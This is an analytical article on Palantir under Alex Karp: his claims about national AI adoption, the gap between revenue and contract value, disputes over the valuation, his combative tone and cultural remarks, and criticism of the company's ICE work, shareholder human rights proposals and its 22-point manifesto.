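In the press release for the third quarter of 2024, Karp had already said that the world would divide into AI haves and have-nots and that Palantir planned "to power the winners". On the February 2026 call, he said that China and America were leading and that parts of the Middle East were adopting AI on a large scale, while Canada, Northern Europe and Europe in general were not. Fortune (2026) reported his prediction that countries without an answer would move very far to the political left and right. By November he was also pointing to political polarisation in America, which failure to adopt AI can't explain, because he considers America the most successful at adopting it. He blamed polarisation there on the movement of value to a few companies.

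The company's sales do show a wide gap. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026:

| Palantir's quarterly revenue | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $883 million | $1,937 million | 119% |
| All other countries | about $298 million | $376 million | about 26% |

The United States supplied 93% of the increase. Palantir sells the same products everywhere but grew more than four times as fast there as in other countries. The difference is evidence about the US market, but it is unclear whether it reflects something about AI or demand for Palantir.

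China is the clearest reason to doubt that Palantir's results show which countries gain from AI. Karp counts China among the leaders and said on the November call that it was "doing exceedingly well at AI", but Palantir doesn't sell there. A country can evidently adopt AI without buying from Palantir, and Canada and Denmark may be doing so on a smaller scale.

Palantir's own decisions also explain some of the gap. Karp said in February that the company lacked the "bandwidth" for difficult work abroad, and sales naturally grow more slowly where a company sends fewer people. Fortune adds that European and Canadian governments give more weight to privacy and to having several suppliers, and often prefer domestic suppliers for critical systems. The United States also has a larger defence budget than any of its allies. Karp blames European procurement for favouring national champions over the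 best product. That may sometimes be true, but it would be an obstacle to buying American software, not to using AI.

Karp's account of a general reluctance to adopt AI also doesn't easily explain why foreign companies held back so much more than foreign governments. In 2025, according to Statementdog, Palantir's revenue from foreign governments rose 47%, while its revenue from foreign companies rose only 2%. In December 2025, France, which Karp described as having one of the clearest ideas of the problem, renewed its intelligence service's contract for three years.

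Independent surveys give a different ranking. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The rate was 42% in Denmark, 38% in Finland and 35% in Sweden, all in the region Karp singled out. Statistics Canada found that 12% of Canadian businesses had used AI to produce goods or services in the year to the second quarter of 2025. The US Census Bureau put the rate for American businesses at 9% at about that time. These rates are not directly comparable, because the three offices asked different questions and the American survey covered only the previous two weeks and included very small firms. Microsoft's estimates for individuals, which use the same method for every country, put the United States 24th in the second half of 2025, with 28% of working-age people using AI, against 46% in Norway and 44% in France.

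Karp could fairly answer that these surveys count a clerk who drafts emails with a chatbot as an adopter, while he is talking about institutions that overhaul their operations. America may well lead in such overhauls, but his evidence for that is Palantir's revenue. The surveys do at least rule out the simpler claim that Northern Europe is hardly using AI at all.

### Revenue up 96%, contracts up 6%

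Palantir's revenue grew 96% in the third quarter of 2026, but the total value of the contracts it signed grew only 6%, to $2.918 billion. South (2026) reported in *Palantir's CEO Just Sent Wall Street a Message It Won't Soon Forget* that analysts focused on the slower growth in contract value.

Revenue and total contract value can diverge because they measure different things. Revenue comes from work delivered during the quarter, much of it under older contracts, such as the record $4.3 billion that Palantir signed in the last quarter of 2025. Total contract value counts everything customers promise to pay under new contracts, including payments years away, so it depends heavily on how long the contracts run. If a customer that used to sign for five years at $10 million a year now signs for one year at $25 million, the contract value falls by half, from $50 million to $25 million, while annual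 revenue from that customer rises to two and a half times what it was.

On the November call, David Glazer, the chief financial officer, said that several contracts worth tens of millions of dollars were shorter than usual because customers were adopting Sovereign AI quickly, and that he expected both length and size to grow. Shorter contracts do reduce growth in contract value. In the first quarter of 2026 it rose 61%, but 135% once Glazer adjusted for the contracts' duration, according to MarketBeat. He gave no adjusted figure in November, when it would have been most useful. Growth in the November results was also measured against a high base, because the $2.8 billion in contracts that Cloud Wars reported for the third quarter of 2025 was a record at the time.

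Still, Palantir signed about $1.26 of new contracts for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, down from about $2.30 a year earlier. The total value left on its existing contracts rose just 2% from the previous quarter. Customers may choose short contracts because they are in a hurry or because they want to be able to leave, and renewals in 2027 will show which is true of Palantir's customers.

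### The valuation dispute

Financial critics object to Palantir's share price, though few now deny that the company is growing. Prior (2026), in *Palantir (NASDAQ: PLTR) Earnings Face Valuation Reckoning*, put the price at roughly 122 times projected 2026 earnings. South gives a market value of $396.5 billion on November 3, after the results, which is about 88 times annualized third-quarter profit.

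Investors who pay a multiple like that are betting on growth. Suppose an investor wants a return of 10% a year for five years, and Palantir then trades at a more ordinary 30 times earnings. Annual profit would have to reach about $21 billion, nearly five times the current rate, even if the company issued no new shares. At its recent growth rate, Palantir would reach that profit years early. If growth slowed sharply, the investor could lose money even if the company was still doing very well.

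Karp has both rejected the usual way of judging value and relied on it. In the November 2025 letter, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), he wrote that Palantir's rise had "confounded most financial analysts and the chattering class", and on the February 2026 call he said that the usual way of viewing value was "obviously no longer relevant". But in November 2026 he said that the commercial business's growth "probably justifies our current valuation". The second argument is better because investors can check it. Some analysts have also become slightly more favourable. The Daily Upside reported in February that the investment bank William Blair found the "frothy" price more reasonable compared with what private investors were paying for other AI companies, though the comparison offers little reassurance if those prices are also too high.

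The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis. In November 2025 his fund disclosed put options on five million Palantir shares. A put gives its owner the right to sell at a fixed price, so it gains value when the shares fall. Headlines reported a $912 million bet, but that was the value of the shares the options covered. Burry said he had paid about $9.2 million for the right to sell at $50 in 2027.

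Karp told CNBC that betting against Palantir and the chipmaker Nvidia, Burry's other target, was "batshit crazy", since those two were making all the money. This misses Burry's point, because a very profitable company can still be overpriced, but that doesn't mean Burry was right. Palantir's shares were at $173 in November 2026 and would have to fall by about 71% before his right to sell them at $50 was worth exercising. According to the headline of Prior's article, Burry had extended his bet into 2027.

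Investors' immediate reactions to the results have been inconsistent. A sell-off followed the November 2025 results, which Paoli (2025) covered in *Palantir CEO celebrates ‘anti-woke’ playbook and ‘cultus’ winning strategy*. Three months later the shares jumped, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *‘We are an n of 1’*.

| Results published | Revenue growth | Reaction of the shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 63% | Fell about 8% the next day |
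| February 2026 | 70% | Rose nearly 8% after hours |
| May 2026 | 85% | Fell about 7% |
| August 2026 | 93% | Rose more than 14% after hours |
| November 2026 | 96% | Rose 1.5%, then fell 3.6% after hours |

Growth was faster each time, but the shares fell after three of the five announcements. A share price already reflects what buyers expect, so it can fall after a record quarter if they had hoped for a better one. It can also fall for reasons outside the company, and in November 2026 investors were selling AI shares generally. The share price movements therefore neither refute nor confirm Karp's claims about models or Europe. In August 2026, however, he treated the results as a vindication, telling the call that "for the first time people believe us".

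Karp closed the November call by thanking the individual investors who had bought early, and said he was driven partly by wanting to make sure that those who had mocked them and the company "are suffering". He named nobody, although the summary above South's article says he did. Anyone who predicted in 2020 that Palantir would never make money was wrong, but critics who said its shares were overpriced have been closer to right. The shares closed at about $207 on the day of the third-quarter results in 2025. A year later they were trading at $173, although revenue had almost doubled.

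## What do critics object to in the tone, and how does Karp answer?

Karp had been taunting doubters on earnings calls long before November 2026. In May 2025 he recalled the years when businesses shied away from Palantir: "We were the freak show," he said, "and we spent 20 years for this moment," as McKenna reported in *Defense contractor Palantir says a ‘massive cultural shift in the U.S.’* (2025). His letter that day quoted Saint Augustine, the Gospel of Matthew and Richard Nixon's speech to his staff on the day he resigned. People mostly remember that speech for his warning that those who hate you win only if you hate them back.

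In his less forgiving letter of November 3, 2025, Karp mocked the "chattering class" and wrote that some detractors had fallen into "a kind of deranged and self-destructive befuddlement", as Mathews reported in *Palantir quarterly revenue hits $1.2B, though shares dip in after-hours trading* (2025). On the call, he told shareholders to "get some popcorn", turn on the television and watch the people who hadn't invested, who he said were "crying".

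In The Motley Fool's *Palantir (PLTR) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Karp also describes Palantir as "completely anti-woke". Later he said that if the 60,000 people he counted as killed by fentanyl had gone to Yale and were not working-class, "we'd be dropping a nuclear bomb" on the South American suppliers. The transcript prints this remark under Sankar's name, but Mathews, who had interviewed Karp that day, attributes it to Karp. His complaint that the deaths of poor people get too little attention is serious, but most of the illicit fentanyl in the United States comes from Mexico, not South America. Karp also said he didn't know "all the efforts we're involved in" against the traffickers, though he was proud of any that Palantir supported.

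### Boasting to investors

Gizmodo's *Palantir CEO Alex Karp Thinks the Haters Are ‘Confounded’ By His Success* mocked the November letter as a strange thing to send investors checking on their money. It cited Karp's claim that outsiders struggle to appraise both Palantir's role in geopolitics and its value "in the vulgar, financial sense", and took this to mean that he considers profit an afterthought. Karp says only that both are hard to judge, although "vulgar" hints that he cares more about the geopolitical role.

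Shareholders who want only numbers lose little by this, because they can skip the letter and read the results. The boasts also have some basis. Karp called the results "arguably the best" that any software company had ever delivered, citing a score of 114 on the "Rule of 40". This measure adds revenue growth to profit margin, and investors consider a total of 40 good. Palantir's revenue grew 63% and its adjusted margin was 51%, but that margin leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares. With the ordinary operating margin of 33%, the score is 96, still more than twice the benchmark.

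The problem is that Karp also uses the results to settle other arguments. "We were right. You were wrong," he said on the call, after describing the educated class that tends to distrust Palantir. Strong sales are good evidence that customers find the software useful, but not of whether ICE should use it.

Karp defended his manner at a New York Times conference on December 3, 2025. He said Wall Street's critique was that "I'm an arrogant prick" and answered, "judge me by the accomplishment". *Alex Karp claps back at Wall Street critics* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that he listed decisions experts had considered stupid at the time, including the direct listing and the focus on government work. He argued that someone who is right a lot should also say they are right about the future. His record is a fair reason to take his business forecasts seriously, though he has missed some, including the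 one for American commercial revenue in 2022.

His other argument was about who suffers for mistakes. He said that executives make terrible decisions, get a government bailout and collect a bonus, while poor people go to prison or die for theirs. He claimed that when Palantir is wrong, "I pay the price every day". That is true financially, since the proxy statement sent to shareholders before the annual meeting lists about 58 million shares in his name (Palantir, 2026), and a $10 fall in the share price would cost him about $580 million on paper. But some of Palantir's mistakes harm other people. If immigration officers act on a wrong address, the person who suffers is whoever opens the door, probably someone who isn't rich.

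Many individual investors enjoy the letters. Amit Kukreja, who has owned the shares since 2021, reads each one aloud on a YouTube livestream. He told Mathews that people give Karp a hard time for his abstractions, but that when you look closely they are "the most real thing you could say". Kukreja has a stake in the company and an audience of fellow enthusiasts, so he may not be typical. Still, Karp said "We power ICE" in November 2025, so shareholders who heard him can't complain later that the company hid it.

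Karp also says he welcomes argument inside the company. He told Mathews that employees regularly use Slack to criticise his views, and that "there is no requirement at Palantir to agree with me" about Ukraine, ICE or Israel. At the December conference he described an "incredibly painful" flat structure that lets him "hear how wrong I am all day". If his description is accurate, employees have unusual freedom for a defence contractor, but that freedom doesn't give them a say over contracts. Some have left over his opinions, according to *Is Alex Karp for real?* (Albergotti, 2025). In 2025, 13 former employees signed an open letter against the company's work with the Trump administration.

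### "At the exclusion of others"

The most contentious passage in the November 2025 letter is about national culture. Karp writes that "we should, indeed must, return to a shared national experience". He explains this as a common identity that promotes certain "ideas, values, culture, and ways of living at the exclusion of others". He also calls it "a mistake to casually proclaim the equality of all cultures and cultural values", and elsewhere he dismisses a "vacant and neutered and hollow pluralism".

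Read literally, Karp is excluding ideas and ways of living, not people. In that sense, every country does what he recommends. A country that believes in equality before the law rejects forced marriage, whoever practises it, and few of Karp's critics would object. The word "casually" also leaves room for someone who still believes, after thinking about it, that cultures are equal.

People live by their cultures, and Karp moves quickly from judging particular values to judging whole cultures. Someone can condemn a practice without ranking the culture in which it occurs, since most cultures contain both the practice and people who oppose it. He also doesn't say which ways of living America should exclude. The passage could refer to forced marriage or to a neighbour speaking Spanish at home. That vagueness is a good reason to object to it, particularly when Karp's company helps the government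 find people to deport.

Palantir is an awkward example for Karp's argument. On the November call he said he wanted to keep the company "tribal", but he also says that half of its employees disagree with him on any given issue. If so, people can work together effectively without agreeing about immigration or war. Karp could answer that they share a mission, but that requires much less agreement than sharing a way of living.

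### Software that restrains the state

A harsher criticism is that the rhetoric shields disputed work from criticism. Albergotti describes one version, in which Karp doesn't believe what he says and changes his politics to suit a business that depends on government money. Karp replied that he has many faults, but being "primarily money driven" is not among them. The timing gives him some support, because he criticized wokeness before the November election decided which party would hold power. According to Paoli, he called it "a form of a thin pagan religion" on the May 2024 call, when Joe Biden was president, and that July he said he would vote against Donald Trump. He was a major donor to both Biden and Kamala Harris.

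Karp may be sincere, though, and still say little about what the software does. The best test of this is his letter of February 2, 2026. The Star's *Palantir CEO defends surveillance tech as US government contracts boost sales* (2026) quotes him as writing that nothing protects people's private lives better than investing in a platform that allows "constraints on government action and investigation through granular permissioning capabilities". He thought this "should indeed be uncontroversial".

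Granular permissioning lets an agency decide which employees may see which records, down to individual items, and for what purpose. An officer investigating smugglers might see border crossings but not medical files. The software also logs each search, so an inspector can later see who looked at what. These controls protect against nosy or corrupt officials, and paper files or a shared spreadsheet offer nothing comparable.

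The platform's constraints are much weaker against the agency itself, because the agency sets the permissions. If its leaders decide, lawfully or not, that officers should see medical files, the software will show them. Only a court, a legislature or a supplier willing to refuse can stop that. Karp is right in his letter that the platform makes constraints possible, but he gives no reason to rank it above a judge's warrant or a law against collecting the data.

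Two days later, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who oversees the city's pension funds, responded in his *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* (2026). He quotes Karp's claim, from the shareholder letter, that the software helps stop the state from making "an unconstitutional intrusion" into citizens' private lives. He argues that a company that describes its government work in terms of values has a heightened duty to have that work independently checked. He asked the independent directors to commission an outside assessment of Palantir's work for the Department of Homeland Security, including ICE, and to publish any non-proprietary findings. Bloomberg's *New York Pension Funds Scrutinize Palantir Over ICE Contract* (2026) put the exposure of New York's pension funds to Palantir shares at $900 million.

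Levine also recalled that in 2020 Palantir said it had "purposefully" declined to work with the branch of ICE that arrests and deports people, because of the risk of "disproportionate immigration enforcement". It has since taken on such work. This is a serious problem for the February letter, because Palantir already sold permissions and audit logs in 2020 and evidently didn't think they were enough.

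The Washington Free Beacon's *NYC Comptroller Harasses Palantir Over ICE's Use Of Its Technology* accused Levine, a Democrat, of using the pension funds to attack ICE. It pointed out that the city had awarded Palantir 14 contracts worth just over $5 million between 2011 and 2016, about half of that for police licences for Gotham. Levine may well have political motives, but the city's old purchases don't bear on whether Palantir's current work for ICE is a risk to shareholders.

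Palantir (2026) answered similar criticism on March 6, in a letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. It denied building a master database of citizens or having any part in tracking protesters, and said Customs and Border Protection, another agency the group had asked about, was not a customer. It also described ELITE, a tool that gives ICE officers the likely addresses of particular people, such as those under a final deportation order or facing serious criminal charges. The data includes any court order that blocks a person's removal, so the tool could prevent some wrongful arrests.

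This is far more informative than anything Karp wrote in February, and it corrects some imprecise accusations, but it doesn't settle the main question. The same letter describes ELITE's targets more broadly as foreign nationals "who meet criteria for removal". That group can include people with no criminal record, and the government decides how many of them to pursue. Palantir accepts that "there is always the risk of misuse" and points to the logs, but says it can't report publicly on the specifics of its human rights checks.

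Karp seems to rely on the logs too. "Nobody likes to see that on American streets," he told Albergotti about ICE's round-ups, before returning to the importance of controlling the border. He believes that elections and other checks still hold officials to account, and a future administration could use the audit trail to examine what ICE is doing now. The prospect of such a review could deter some abuses, but the review itself would come too late for anyone ICE had already wrongly deported.

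### The board's answer

The board does not appear to have answered Levine publicly. It did respond to a similar request from the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order that owns shares. In December 2025, the sisters filed a proposal asking Palantir to publish a human rights assessment covering all its products. According to Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which supported the proposal, the board advised shareholders to vote against it, arguing that the assessment would provide no "materially useful information" and citing its duty of confidentiality to customers.

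Confidentiality is a weak answer to Levine, who had asked only for non-proprietary findings, though it is a reasonable objection to publishing details of military or police work. The claim that an assessment would be useless is also hard to accept, because Palantir keeps saying the press has misunderstood its products, and an outside reviewer with access to the logs could show that the company is right.

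The proposal failed with 13% of the vote at the annual meeting on June 3, which lasted less than 20 minutes. Investor Advocates for Social Justice calculated that 56% of shareholders outside the company's leadership had supported it, including Norges Bank, which manages Norway's sovereign wealth fund, and New York City's pension funds.

The 56% is probably too high. The group says it subtracted the insiders' shares as listed in the proxy statement, but that list includes about 59 million ten-vote shares that insiders could soon acquire through options and stock awards but could not yet vote. If the group subtracted those too, it removed nearly 600 million votes that nobody had cast, and the published percentages imply that outside support was closer to a third. Even a third is a substantial protest, but the proposal had no chance of passing while the founders controlled almost half the votes.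 The sisters filed it again in October 2026, and Palantir was still refusing.

Karp says he sets out his assumptions so that people can debate them, and Palantir does debate them to some extent. It told the Electronic Frontier Foundation that it held more than 15 long discussions in 2026 with people concerned about human rights. But outsiders can't usefully debate whether the software restrains ICE if only Palantir and ICE can see how it works.

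### The 22 points

In April 2026 these themes reached a far larger audience when Palantir posted a 22-point statement on X, drawn from Karp and Zamiska's book *The Technological Republic*. The post had 32 million views within days, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. In it, Palantir said that Silicon Valley has a "moral debt" to America for enabling its success, suggested that America should consider ending its all-volunteer military so that everyone shares the risk of war, and called for undoing the "postwar neutering of Germany and Japan".

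The last two points return to the November letter. According to them, some cultures have "produced wonders", while others are "middling, and worse, regressive and harmful", and Americans should resist "a vacant and hollow pluralism". Tech Policy Press' *Palantir’s Manifesto Is as Subtle as a MAGA Hat* (2026) quotes the statement's question, "But inclusion into what?" It is a good question, but the points on culture don't answer it. They also don't name the harmful cultures, so they are still as vague as the letter. The Tech Policy Press critic thought nothing in the statement would be out of place in a modern version of Mussolini's regime.

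DW's *Palantir* (2026) reports that Cas Mudde, a Dutch political scientist who studies populism, similarly called the statement "Technofascism pure!" He read it as a call for an authoritarian America to dominate the world, with surveillance companies in control. He urged Europe to stop signing new contracts with Palantir and to divest from it.

The text doesn't fully support the label. National renewal, military strength and a ranking of cultures are all familiar themes of the far right, but the statement doesn't call for an end to elections or independent courts. Parts of it are also milder than its reputation suggests. DW notes that one point warns against looking to politics to nourish the soul, and another recommends pausing instead of celebrating after defeating an enemy, advice Karp hasn't always followed on his earnings calls.

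Smith, in *The philosopher king of Palantir*, finds the book's preface more measured than the post and closer to "corporate hype" than prophecy. There, Karp defends democracy but says its legitimacy will require more "economic and technical output". That is an odd basis for legitimacy, because a dictatorship can also raise output. Democratic governments usually claim legitimacy from the consent of voters, as Karp's 2019 argument about "elected representatives and judges" implied.

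Palantir does not appear to have replied to Mudde. Its defenders say that it merely improves the plumbing of large bureaucracies. According to Smith, Rory Stewart, a former British minister, accepts the comparison but worries about relying on American plumbers who could cut off the supply. A government could share this worry without thinking Palantir fascist, especially when the company openly says which country's power it wants to strengthen. One British MP called the statement "the ramblings of a supervillain", and Victoria Collins, a Liberal Democrat, said that Palantir should be "nowhere near our public services".
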